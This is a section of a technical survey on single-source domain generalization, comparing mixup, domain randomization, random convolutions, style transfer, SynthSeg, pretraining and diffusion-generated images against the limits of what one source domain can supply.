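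Another useful comparison would be learned noise combined with fixed-strength label smoothing. If that also scored about 70% on CIFAR-10-C, neither the interpolation nor the link between noise and label would matter much. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect this, because mixed images with smoothed labels were barely better than label smoothing alone. But they mixed different images together, so the comparison is indirect.

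### Manifold intrusion

The main objection to mixing is that an interpolated example can have the wrong label. Guo and colleagues show MNIST images in which a 1 averaged with a 5 looks like a handwritten 8. Mixup labels this image half "1" and half "5", while similar training images are labeled "8". They call this manifold intrusion, because the mixed example lands among the valid ones. Their proof uses the fact that every valid example has exactly one correct class, while a mixture of two classes always has a divided label. If the mixture coincides with a valid example, no classifier can fit both labels, and training underfits.

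Mixup with a default α did no better than ordinary training on four of the eight datasets Guo and colleagues tested. The error rose from 0.52% to 0.57% on MNIST, and from 7.68% to 7.88% on a version of CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images. On full CIFAR-10, it fell from 5.53% to 4.24%. These tests show that mixing can hurt, though they don't involve a domain shift, and intrusion may not be the only cause of the failures.

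Guo and colleagues' solution, AdaMixUp, also learned how to mix, and came three years before Qiao and Peng's work. One network chooses a range of mixing weights for each pair of images, and another tries to distinguish mixed images from original ones, which steers the weights away from mixtures that look real. This lowered the CIFAR-10 error to 3.52%, or 3.83% without the second network. The second network helped much more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, reducing the error from 24.75% to 20.97%. AdaMixUp did worse when it mixed features near the end of the classifier, possibly because real and mixed examples are harder to tell apart there.

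*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes another option, a local form of mixup that mixes only examples that are close together. This restriction may also remove much of the benefit of mixup. When Zhang and colleagues mixed each image only with one of its 200 nearest neighbours, the error was 4.98%, compared with 4.24% for random pairs.

*FIXED* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identifies a further problem when there are several source domains, which is that mixup blends domain with class. A sketched giraffe may have features close to those of a photographed horse, so a mixture involving one can land among examples of the other. In the paper's tests, plain mixup scored below ERM on PACS (80.9% against 81.2%), on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles (62.1% against 63.0%), and on a digit benchmark (75.0% against 75.6%). But mixing across domains isn't always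 harmful. On recognizing human activities from body sensors, plain mixup averaged 47.7% against 44.5% for ERM.

FIXED uses the adversarial branch from Ganin and Lempitsky's method to learn features that don't reveal the source domain, then mixes those features. It also adds a loss that keeps the classes further apart. Together they raised accuracy on PACS to 85.7%. Adding the loss to plain mixup gave 83.3%, so it explains a good part of the improvement. But FIXED needs several labelled source domains to learn which features to ignore. With a single source, an augmented domain could perhaps serve as the second, but training would then make the features invariant only to the synthetic noise.

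Qiao and Peng's method avoids the usual form of intrusion because it never averages a 1 with a 5. But it can still produce wrong labels if the noise changes what the features represent. For example, if noise turns a 3 into an 8, labeling it 96% "3" is almost as wrong as labeling it 100% "3".

### Calibration under shift

Besides accuracy, calibration is a reason to soften labels. A hospital needs to know how far to trust each prediction. A model is well calibrated if its predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

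In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean and corrupted images. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean calibration error | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 94.74 | 3.34 | 75.45 | 17.56 |
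| Mixup | 95.60 | 14.03 | 79.25 | 12.44 |
| Mixup with gradient penalty | 96.04 | 7.54 | 80.75 | 7.25 |

Mixup improved calibration on corrupted images but made it much worse on clean ones. A likely explanation is that mixup lowers confidence everywhere. Lower confidence helps on corrupted images, where ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, and hurts on clean images, where their confidence was about right. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) also describes underconfidence as a known problem with mixup.

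*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) helps explain the effect with a small example. The input is either −1 or 1, and the positive class makes up 25% of cases at −1 and 75% at 1. A logistic model trained with ERM matches both frequencies exactly. Its predictions between the two points follow an S-shaped curve, but the mixed labels lie on a straight line. The mixup model needs a flatter curve to fit those labels too, so it predicts slightly less than 75% at 1.

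*Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) found that mixup's calibration is very sensitive to α, which controls the strength of mixing. In single-domain generalization, the best α for the source may be wrong for the target, and there is no target data to tune it on.

Hu and colleagues also tested NoisyMix, which mixes features and injects noise, and so resembles Qiao and Peng's approach more closely than plain mixup does. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10-C was 20.76%, worse than with no mixing. Yet it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 49.4% to 71.6%, so a large gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee trustworthy confidence. Adding a penalty on how steeply the loss changes around each example reduced calibration error on CIFAR-10-C to 7.77%. This penalty resembles one that Volpi and colleagues derived from their worst-case objective, so the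 adversarial part of learned noise might also improve calibration. Qiao and Peng's mixing ablation doesn't test this, because it measures only accuracy.

The evidence on label smoothing alone is more favourable, though it comes from language models. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) treats the test tasks as a shift from the instruction-tuning data. Label smoothing lowered calibration error in all the models tested, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Better labels for mixed images can also help. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) replaces overlaid images with realistic in-between ones, re-annotates their labels, and reports significantly better calibration than with mixup.

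### Shifts that label mixing cannot represent

Mixing labels doesn't create new class frequencies. In ordinary mixup, the mixed labels have the same average as the source labels. If 5% of the patients in a screening programme are ill, the mixed training data also contain 5% illness on average, even if the model will be used at a specialist clinic where 30% of patients are ill. Smoothing always moves the average towards equal frequencies. With two classes and the values from the worked example, 5% becomes 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.6%. Smoothing would make the same change even if the new hospital had fewer ill patients than the source.

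Label mixing also cannot reproduce a change in what a label means. The second hospital has a lower threshold for calling a shadow a nodule, so only the scans between the two thresholds need new labels. Smoothing adds a small probability of "nodule" to scans without one, regardless of the shadow's size. Learnable mixup varies this probability with the noise, which contains no information about the second hospital's threshold. A soft label also cannot represent a class that is missing from the source, as can happen in what Khoee and colleagues call heterogeneous domain generalization, where domains may have entirely different sets of labels.

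The calibration results above therefore provide little evidence about these cases. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the earlier studies of calibration under shift that it reviews all changed the inputs, and none examined a change in the label distribution.

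## The case for broad random variation

A simpler alternative to searching for damaging changes is to vary the training images randomly and widely. Robotics researchers call this domain randomization. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to Jakobi's 1997 "Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis" for robot controllers evolved in simulation. Jakobi recommended completely randomizing every aspect of the simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomizing the rest.

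If a table has a different colour in every training image, its colour carries no information about where an object is, and relying on it can't lower the loss. The object's outline stays informative, so the network learns to use that instead. With enough of this variety, Tobin and colleagues expect the real world to look to the network like one more variation.

This argument needs only functional coverage, since outlines can still show where the objects are in a photograph unlike any training image. Some supporters aim for more, including Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who define the goal as support coverage in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. Support coverage seems unnecessary for textures but is probably closer to necessary for physical quantities such as friction, because training only on dry floors doesn't require a controller to learn how to handle slippery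 ones.

### What to randomize

For each training image, Tobin and colleagues randomized the positions of the objects, lights and camera, as well as the texture of every surface. Each texture was a plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern. They also placed up to ten distractor objects in the scene. A robot using detectors trained on these images picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables.

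Their ablations show that some kinds of variety matter much more than others. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped considerably when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving distractors out of training raised the average error on real tables with distractors from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random pixel noise changed the error by at most 0.1 cm, which fits the earlier argument against pixel noise.

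The detectors' error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images and about 1.5 cm on real ones. The detectors were accurate enough for grasping, but real images were still harder for them than another random variation of the simulation would have been.

### Random convolutions

Most image collections don't come with a simulator. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) randomizes existing images instead. Its method, RandConv, passes each image through a convolutional layer with random weights before it reaches the classifier. A k-by-k filter replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of the patch around it, across all three colour channels. RandConv draws k from 1, 3, 5 and 7, then draws the weights from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²), which keeps the output's overall scale about the same as the input's.

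With k = 1, this randomly recolours the image. In a grey image the three channels are equal, so each output channel is the grey value times the sum of three random weights. Suppose the three sums are 1.2, −0.5 and 0.1. Ink with the value 2 becomes (2.4, −1.0, 0.2) everywhere in the digit, and background with the value −0.4 becomes (−0.48, 0.2, −0.04). Both colours change, but the boundary between ink and background stays in the same place.

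Larger filters also change texture. Xu and colleagues prove that a random filter roughly preserves how similar two patches are, so regions with a uniform texture stay uniform and large shapes survive, but shapes smaller than the filter are lost. A variant of the method blends the filtered image with the original in random proportions. An additional loss encourages the network to give the same prediction for three random versions of an image.

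On the digit benchmark, the blended version raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 72.9%, and accuracy on SVHN from 33.4% to 57.5%. Like Qiao and Peng, Xu and colleagues chose their settings by average accuracy on the four targets. This probably matters less here, because replacing just 10% of the training images with 1-by-1 versions gave 69.2%. Ordinary colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, gave only 57.0%. Both methods change colours randomly, so the breadth of the variation seems to matter a lot.

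Choi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization*, found that large filters often destroy the content of an image. They instead apply one small 3-by-3 filter repeatedly, between one and ten times. Repeating a filter lets distant pixels affect each other, but pixels near the centre still have the most influence, so the image stays recognizable for longer. Repeating the same random filter averaged 78.3% accuracy on the digits, compared with 74.7% for drawing a new one each time. The full method adds random contrast changes and small random shifts in where the filter reads its pixels. The table shows accuracy in percent, from their own runs.

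| Target | ERM | RandConv | Progressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32.5 | 61.7 | 69.7 |
| MNIST-M | 54.9 | 84.5 | 82.3 |
| SYN | 42.3 | 67.9 | 79.8 |
| USPS | 78.2 | 85.3 | 93.7 |
| Average | 52.0 | 74.8 | 81.4 |

The method improved results on USPS, where the adversarial methods gained almost nothing. The number of repetitions is random, so many training images change only mildly, which may explain why the method also works on domains close to the source. The augmentation lengthened a training step from 3.3 to 12.0 milliseconds and added no computation at test time.

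Gains on PACS were smaller. With a single source domain, accuracy averaged over the four possible sources was 63.2% for ERM, 67.5% for RandConv and 68.9% for the progressive version. In an easier setting with three source domains, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 72.0%, but accuracy on photographs fell from 86.8% to 81.8%. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and they suggest that the texture cues learned there help on photographs and hurt on sketches. Removing such cues therefore lowers accuracy when the target domain shares them.

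*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Single-source Domain Generalization in Medical Image Segmentation* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2022) independently tested RandConv on outlining abdominal organs. Results were measured by Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Models trained on MRI scans and tested on CT scans scored 62.4 with ERM and 76.6 with RandConv. In the other direction, the scores were 77.3 and 80.7. These are natural shifts between two types of scanner, so RandConv's gains extend beyond digits.

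However, RandConv lowered the score for the liver by about four points in both directions. Su and colleagues argue that unconstrained random augmentation can "over-generalize", and that in medical images a tissue's brightness helps identify it. Their method applies random but smooth brightness curves to each organ separately, and uses the gradient of the loss to decide which regions should change less. It scored 83.1 on CT and 88.6 on MRI. Without the gradient guidance, the MRI score was 85.5, so random variation suited to the task accounts for most of the improvement over ERM.

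### Style transfer

A third way to produce variety is to repaint each training image in the style of another picture. The usual method, adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), runs both pictures through a network and changes every feature value h of the training image to

h′ = σ_style × (h − μ_content) / σ_content + μ_style

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature channel in each picture. A decoder then turns the features back into an image. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in a street scene, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in a painting. A value of 3 is two standard deviations above the street scene's mean, so it becomes 5 + 2 × 2 = 9. The strongest responses stay in the same positions, which preserves the layout, while the channel's overall level and spread now match the painting's.

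A method can also vary the same statistics inside the classifier, without a decoder. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe several methods that swap or mix them between training images, and report an objection by Fan and colleagues that images from a single source differ too little for this to add much. Fan and colleagues instead multiply each channel's mean and standard deviation by random factors that average one, so the perturbation doesn't have to be learned.

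Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, examined which properties of the styles matter. They trained segmentation networks on GTAV, the video game images, and tested them on real street photographs from BDD100k, Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and averaged results over three runs.

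Without style transfer, the mean mIoU over the three targets was 23.1. Repainting each image once, in a style drawn from 10,000 paintings, raised it to 32.5. Earlier work had used pools of 8 or 15 styles. With 15 styles, the improvement was no clearer than with simple colour distortion, and making three versions of each image from the same 15 styles helped less than enlarging the pool. The full method, StyleMixDG, uses several paintings per image, keeps 20% of the training samples unpainted, adds colour distortion, and reached 34.4.

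The texture complexity of the paintings made almost no difference. Pools of 10,000 paintings with low, medium and high complexity gave 32.1, 32.2 and 32.2. An earlier study had found that complexity mattered, and Eisenhardt and colleagues think the effect averages out in a large enough pool.

They also took styles from the target photographs, which ordinary domain generalization would not allow, but paintings still worked better. If the benefit came from making training images look like the targets, the target photographs should have worked better. This is good evidence for the functional view, but only a partial test, because AdaIN copies channel statistics and not everything that makes a photograph look real.

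The approach has a smaller advantage on larger networks. With ResNet-50, StyleMixDG scored 39.5, and GTR, an earlier style-based method that also uses a consistency loss, scored 35.2. With ResNet-101, StyleMixDG scored 41.4 and GTR 40.8, while three more complex methods scored 42.4, 44.9 and 47.5. In a different training set-up with ResNet-50, colour distortion alone raised the score from 31.5 to 37.9, and StyleMixDG raised it to 40.7. Colour distortion, the simplest form of random variation, therefore provided about 70% of the gain.

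Some classes also benefited far more than others. With ResNet-50, the score for roads rose from 44.6 to 80.2, while the score for trains fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that repainting can damage small objects and remove differences between classes that only texture distinguishes. The experiment also isn't strictly limited to one source, because the networks start from ImageNet weights and the styles come from thousands of outside pictures. Neither provides labelled street scenes, but both add visual variety that GTAV lacks.

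### SynthSeg

The strongest real-world success is probably SynthSeg, a network that outlines the structures in brain scans. An MRI scanner can make the same tissue bright or dark depending on its settings, and a network trained on one setting often fails on another. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained theirs without any real scans. They started from 1,020 label maps, which record the structure at each point of a brain but contain no brightness values, and generated a new synthetic scan at every training step:

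1. Pick a label map and deform it randomly.
2. For each structure, draw an average brightness between 0 and 255 and a spread between 0 and 35, and fill the structure with random values from that distribution.
3. Add artefacts, such as brightness that drifts smoothly across the image.
4. Blur and resample the scan to imitate a random slice thickness and spacing.

The synthetic images often look nothing like real scans, because fluid, grey matter and white matter can have any combination of brightnesses. The labels are still exact, since each image is generated from its own label map.

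Billot and colleagues tested the network on real scans of six types. The table shows Dice scores out of 100 for four of the test sets. The supervised network was trained on real T1 scans, a common type of MRI. TTA and SIFA are domain adaptation methods, and SAMSEG fits a statistical model to each new scan. Dashes mark combinations that they did not test or that a method cannot handle.

| Test scans | Supervised | TTA | SIFA | SAMSEG | SynthSeg |
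|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, same dataset as the supervised training | 91 | – | – | 85 | 88 |
| T2 | – | 82 | 82 | 82 | 86 |
| FLAIR, 5 mm slices | – | 71 | 73 | 64 | 78 |
| CT, 3 mm slices | – | 46 | 62 | 71 | 76 |

SynthSeg scored three points lower than the supervised network on the domain that network was trained on, but an average of 2.5 points higher on four other sets of T1 scans. On every new type of scan, it beat methods that had adapted to that type. The segmentations were also useful for measuring disease. In the thick-slice FLAIR scans, the difference in hippocampus size between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people was 1.24 standard deviations when measured with SynthSeg and 0.53 with SAMSEG, compared with a reference value of 1.38 from high-resolution scans.

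In ablations by Billot and colleagues, retraining the network for each target with brightness and resolution matched to that target lowered the score by an average of 2.6 points. Narrowing the brightness range slightly for all targets made almost no difference, but narrowing it further lowered the score by 2.1 points, possibly because it excluded values found in real scans. Covering the real range of brightness therefore seems to matter, and some variety beyond realistic values seems to help as well. Billot and colleagues suggest that the extra variety compensates for wrong assumptions in the generator, such as Gaussian brightness within each structure.

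SynthSeg is not strictly a single-source result. Billot and colleagues tuned the ranges on a validation set that included a few real scans of two of the target types, though not FLAIR or CT, and they used label maps from over a thousand people. Adding 1,000 automatically produced maps to the 20 manual ones raised the score by 4.7 points for the 30 test subjects with the most enlarged ventricles, so randomly deforming a few brains had not fully replaced real anatomical variety.

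In *SIAM*, Valabregue, Khemir and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this dependence on many brains. They use only six carefully annotated heads, randomizing brightness and randomly thickening or thinning the tissues in steps of 0.25 mm. On 301 subjects from eight datasets, their model matched or outperformed existing methods for brain structures, and it also outlines the skull, blood vessels and skin. They point out that SynthSeg-style training reproduces systematic errors in its label maps. For example, one widely used program labels part of the neighbouring claustrum as putamen, and networks trained on its maps learn the same mistake, which randomizing brightness cannot correct.

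Researchers have since extended the approach to other scans. *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (2025) says the usual practice is to make artefacts much stronger than they ever are in real scans. *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields* (2025) applies the approach to cheaper scanners with very weak magnetic fields. It reports that mixing real and synthetic images in training generally makes results worse, although fine-tuning on real scans afterwards had helped in earlier work. *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Methods for Generic MRI Multi-Organ Abdominal Segmentation* (2025) found that a SynthSeg-style network trained only on CT label maps was slightly less accurate than the other methods. The approach is still useful when annotated MRI scans are scarce, but it doesn't outperform training on real data for every organ and benchmark.

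### Robots and the range of variation

Robotics researchers have taken the idea from locating objects to handling them. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes how randomizing images and physics let a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom turn objects in its fingers, and how later work extended this to a Rubik's Cube.

*AffordSim* (2026) tested how widely to randomize. Policies trained only in simulation had to pick up a real banana and put it on a plate. During the test, the objects' positions varied within a 10 cm window. The table shows the success rate of Pi 0.5, a general-purpose robot model, over ten attempts per setting.

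| Range of positions in training | Simulated demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10% |
| 10 cm | 300 | 30% |
| 15 cm | 675 | 40% |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 50% |

Training on a wider range than the robot would face seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 30% and 50% is two successes, and the widest setting also had four times as many demonstrations as the 10 cm setting. Two other policies stopped improving at 10 and 15 cm.

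Jin and colleagues tested what to vary on a much larger scale, with over 10,000 attempts on real robots. Varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting, and choosing new random settings for every frame worked better than keeping one setting for a whole attempt. More realistic rendering and physics also improved results, with diminishing returns. These gains count against the strongest form of the randomization argument, in which realism is unnecessary, but they don't show that randomization fails.

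Making the range too wide can make a policy perform worse on the real robot. Domain randomization usually maximizes a policy's average performance over all the simulated worlds. If some simulated floors are icy, a cautious walk may have the best average even though a faster one would work on the actual floor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such policies can be conservative even on the robot they were designed for, and that implausible combinations of settings can teach them to ignore things that matter. It recommends measuring the real robot first and randomizing only what remains uncertain.

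In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a medium range of randomization worked best. The error in a walking robot's forward speed was 0.20 m/s after training with the medium range, compared with 0.35 with a narrow range and 0.27 with a wide one. Randomization can also make little difference. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports no clear benefit from randomizing the strength of the motors' responses.

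A common reply is to widen the range gradually. In automatic domain randomization, which produced the Rubik's Cube result, training starts with narrow ranges and widens each one when the policy performs well enough. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this as a curriculum. Qiao and Peng's augmented domains also move away from the source during training, but adversarial noise moves them towards changes that make the network fail, whereas the randomization ranges grow where the policy succeeds. Because the policy's performance determines the distribution, this is no longer purely random augmentation.

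Gradual widening makes a broad range easier to learn, but it doesn't remove the trade-off by itself, since the policy still has to cope with the final range. *Physical AI* also notes that a range that includes the true value may be of little use if training almost never samples near it. Some robotics methods address this by adjusting the simulator until its behaviour matches recordings from the real robot. In single-domain generalization, the designer has no recordings from the target and has to choose the range, or the rule for widening it, using the source data and general knowledge.

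## The case that one source cannot supply the missing shifts

Sceptics of both approaches argue that a designer can't learn from source data which changes to prepare for. The designer must know or assume something about the target domains. If the assumption is wrong, neither a better search nor a wider range of random changes will help.

### Why no method can guarantee success

Suppose a model trains on scans in which no shadow measures between 4 and 6 mm. It may then be used at hospital A, which calls shadows of this size nodules, or at hospital B, which doesn't. The source data are the same in both cases, and any answer the model gives for such a shadow is right at exactly one of the two hospitals. If A and B are equally likely, every method has an expected accuracy of 50% on these shadows. Augmentation doesn't change this, because the augmented images depend only on the source data and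 the designer's choices.

Doing better requires an assumption that links source and target, such as that all the hospitals use the same threshold. The argument rules out a guarantee for every possible target, but it doesn't show that a method will fail on the targets it is used on in practice.

Two years after their paper on learned noise, Qiao and Peng (2023) wrote in *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that "generalizing to arbitrary test distributions is impossible". They also criticized the worst-case objective for two reasons. A radius large enough to include real shifts also includes implausible ones, and optimizing for those makes a model too pessimistic and its predictions unconfident. The worst distributions within the radius also may not be the ones most closely connected to future targets.

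### Structure among several known domains

Their new method starts from several known domains, which they call groups, and links related groups in a graph. For weather events, each US state can be a group, with a link between neighbouring states. Without such a map, the method estimates distances between groups from the features of a network trained with ERM. It then measures how central each group is by counting how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Training solves

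minimize over f: max over q { Σₑ qₑ Rₑ(f) − λ D(q, p) }

Here Rₑ(f) is the loss of model f on group e, q is a set of weights that add up to one, p is a set of weights based on centrality, and D is the distance between q and p. Without the last term, the maximum would put all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The penalty moves weight towards central groups, so training concentrates on groups that are difficult and central.

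If three states lie in a row, only the middle one is between two others, so its centrality is 1 and the others' is 0. The method exponentiates these values and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If a few unusual storms give one of the outer states a very high loss, the penalty limits how much training focuses on it.

Qiao and Peng report an improvement of 9.56% over the best earlier method when their method uses a map of neighbouring states. But this version counts paths from training groups to test groups, so it needs the targets' positions on the map, though not their data. With a single source there is only one group, and its weight must be 1. The objective then reduces to ERM, so the new method adds nothing to ERM in single-domain generalization, the problem that learned noise was meant to solve.

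### Two ways to miss a condition

An augmentation method can miss a condition by chance. If each draw has a 0.001 probability of producing fog, the chance that 1,000 independent draws contain no fog is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. With 5,000 draws, it falls below 1%. Training usually involves far more draws, so only very rare conditions are likely to be missed entirely. But a handful of foggy images may not improve the network much. Learned augmentation has an advantage with rare conditions, because a search for high losses should find fog if the network performs badly on it.

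The other possibility is that the family of alterations can't produce the condition at all. Random changes to brightness and colour will never create a new type of vehicle, however many are drawn, and searching within the same family can't create one either.

A family of synthesized domains can also cover most of each factor's range and still exclude most targets. Suppose ten factors vary independently, and the training range covers 90% of the values of each. It then covers only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of their combinations. Covering 90% of the combinations would require covering about 99% of each factor's values. Real factors are often correlated, which usually makes coverage higher than this calculation suggests. The calculation also describes only support coverage, not error rates.

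### The convex-hull result

In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) use the convex hull of the training domains to determine which unseen domains a model can be expected to handle. The hull is the set of all mixtures of those domains, such as 70% photographs and 30% paintings. Such a mixture contains images from both domains but none halfway between them, so no mixture of photographs and paintings contains a cartoon.

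The definition therefore includes a tolerance. The divergence between two domains measures how well the best classifier of a given type can tell them apart, and ε is the largest divergence between any two mixtures. A target counts as out-of-distribution only if its divergence from every mixture exceeds ε. For a target inside the hull, the error is at most

source error + 2ε + label disagreement

and for a target outside it, at most

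source error + ε + δ + label disagreement

where the source error is a weighted average over the training domains and δ is the target's divergence from the nearest mixture. The proof assumes two classes and a fixed true labelling rule in each domain. A different threshold for nodules would show up in the last term.

With one source, the hull contains only that source and ε is zero. The bound becomes the sum of the source error, δ and the label disagreement, which is essentially the earlier single-source, single-target bound that the proof starts from. Any target that the classifiers can distinguish from the source then lies outside the hull. Augmented domains could enlarge the hull, which is how Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain the benefits of augmentation and pretraining.

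However, both results are upper bounds. If the source error is 5%, δ is 0.5 and the labels agree, the bound allows an error of up to 55%, but the actual error could still be 5%. The theorem shows where the guarantee weakens, but it doesn't prove that models fail there.

In the paper's experiments, networks learned to tell birds from cats using upright images and images rotated by 60°. More training data reduced the error on small unseen rotations, but on large ones the error stayed high and sometimes rose as the training set grew. The pattern was the same for blur, when networks trained on images at levels 0 and 3 were tested at levels up to 20. These results are some evidence that more data from the same domains can fail to help with a distant target.

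### A causal account of coverage

A blanket demand for coverage seems too strict, because a model doesn't need to see every wall colour to recognize a chair. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, separate core factors, which determine the label, from non-core factors such as style, background and pose. They prove that a model makes the best possible predictions on a target if three conditions hold:

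1. The model minimizes the loss on the source.
2. Its predictions don't change when only non-core factors change.
3. Every core factor in the target also appears in the source.

The third condition requires support coverage only for the core factors, so non-core factors can take values that never occur in the source. In a street scene, a model that meets the second condition can handle unfamiliar weather, but the theorem does not guarantee that it can handle an unfamiliar type of vehicle.

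The theorem also assumes that the same process turns factors into images in every domain, and that core factors determine labels in the same way. The assumption about labels excludes hospitals with different thresholds. In practice, the theorem's second condition is the harder problem, since it covers all non-core values, including untested ones. Training on pairs of images that share their core factors and differ in the rest is one way to encourage it. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred pairs, made by replacing an image's background, improved generalization significantly. Pairs made by cropping, scaling or flipping were not effective. Choosing useful pairs requires some knowledge of which factors will change.

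### Augmentation aimed at known nuisances

People who know the field often know which features vary between domains without helping to predict the label. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomize these features and preserve the varying features that do help. In photographs from wildlife cameras, the exact arrangement of trees doesn't help identify the animal, but the habitat does, because African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. Their augmentation cuts out an animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has also recorded the species.

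On new cameras, the score was 30.2 without augmentation, 33.3 with RandAugment (a general-purpose set of random image changes) and 36.5 with the targeted method. The gain was much larger for finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Hospitals stain their slides slightly differently, so the targeted method randomly varies the stain colours without changing the shapes of the cells. Accuracy was 65.2% without augmentation, 75.3% with RandAugment and 90.5% with the targeted method.

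Varying stain colours is a random augmentation, so the result supports choosing the right kind of change and isn't evidence against random variation in general. The models also had more than one source, since the wildlife models trained on 243 cameras and the tumour models on three hospitals. A designer could vary stain colours with data from only one hospital, but the wildlife method needs backgrounds from other cameras.

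The paper's theory, which concerns linear regression, explains why extra images from the same domains may not be enough. If there are fewer training domains than domain-level features, a model can use nuisance features to identify an image's domain and predict the label from that. More domains can remove this ambiguity, as can an augmentation that removes the nuisance features. A single source contains no variation between domains, so the designer has to specify which features are useful and which are nuisances.

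### Pretraining and the meaning of "single source"

The most direct remedy is real data from more places. Even 70 labelled images of house numbers helped M-ADA a lot. When nobody can collect such data for the task, a network pretrained on a large general collection may help, because that collection may already include similar conditions.

CLIP, a model trained on a vast collection of captioned web images, is the best-known case. It does well on sketches, paintings and other images where earlier networks trained mostly on photographs failed. Near-copies of the test images in its training data can't fully explain this. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test sets, and performance didn't drop significantly.

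But removing near-copies of the test sketches leaves most other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) looked for whole domains instead. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions such as drawings and paintings. In a 200-million-image version of LAION, at least 7.9% of the images were renditions, or about 16 million. After the earlier pruning, at least 6.4% were still renditions, or about 12 million.

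Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models on 57 million natural images, with the renditions filtered out. These models did noticeably worse on renditions, and the researchers conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. That seems a little strong as a general conclusion, since they also found that training on one domain helps somewhat with the other. But their experiment gives better evidence of whether CLIP can handle a domain it has never seen than the pruning study does.

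A pretrained model therefore isn't strictly single-source. Its labelled data for the task may come from only one source, but its pretraining images come from many. This applies to a lesser extent to networks pretrained on ImageNet, where at least 0.4% of the training images, or about 5,000, are renditions. The problem is larger when such a network is trained for a task on sketches and tested on photographs, because its pretraining already included over a million images, most of them photographs. This hardly matters to a hospital, which can legitimately use pretraining to get a better model, but it matters a lot for a claim about what one source can supply.

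Pretraining doesn't cover every shift either. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the domains and classes in CLIP's training data while keeping the model and training process fixed. More diverse domains improved generalization, but CLIP still failed on some domains. Training on some classes from a domain didn't always help CLIP recognize other classes in that domain, so sketches of dogs and horses may not be enough for it to recognize a sketched giraffe.

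### Images from diffusion models

Diffusion models pretrained on web-scale data can generate new training images. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt. A designer who has only clear daytime street scenes can ask for the same streets in fog.

Such images may help less than their appearance suggests. In *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors on 19,395 clear daytime images, then added 11,233 generated ones showing night, rain, fog and clear weather. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. For a standard detector, the average over four target conditions rose only from 25.3 to 25.9. With one alternative detector design, the score in fog fell from 31.8 to 31.3, and with another, the score on rainy nights fell from 14.3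 to 13.9. The generated images clustered tightly in feature space, and the researchers suggest that detectors learn artefacts such as physically impossible fog.

Adding synthetic images can therefore lower accuracy on a particular target, but the drops were small and the average rose for all four detector designs tested, by at most 2.9 points. The full method, which separates style from content in the features and blends the real and generated domains, reached 32.2, or 34.7 with a component borrowed from domain adaptation. But its prompts named the same weather and lighting conditions as the test sets, so the method used knowledge of the targets that a true single-source problem wouldn't provide.

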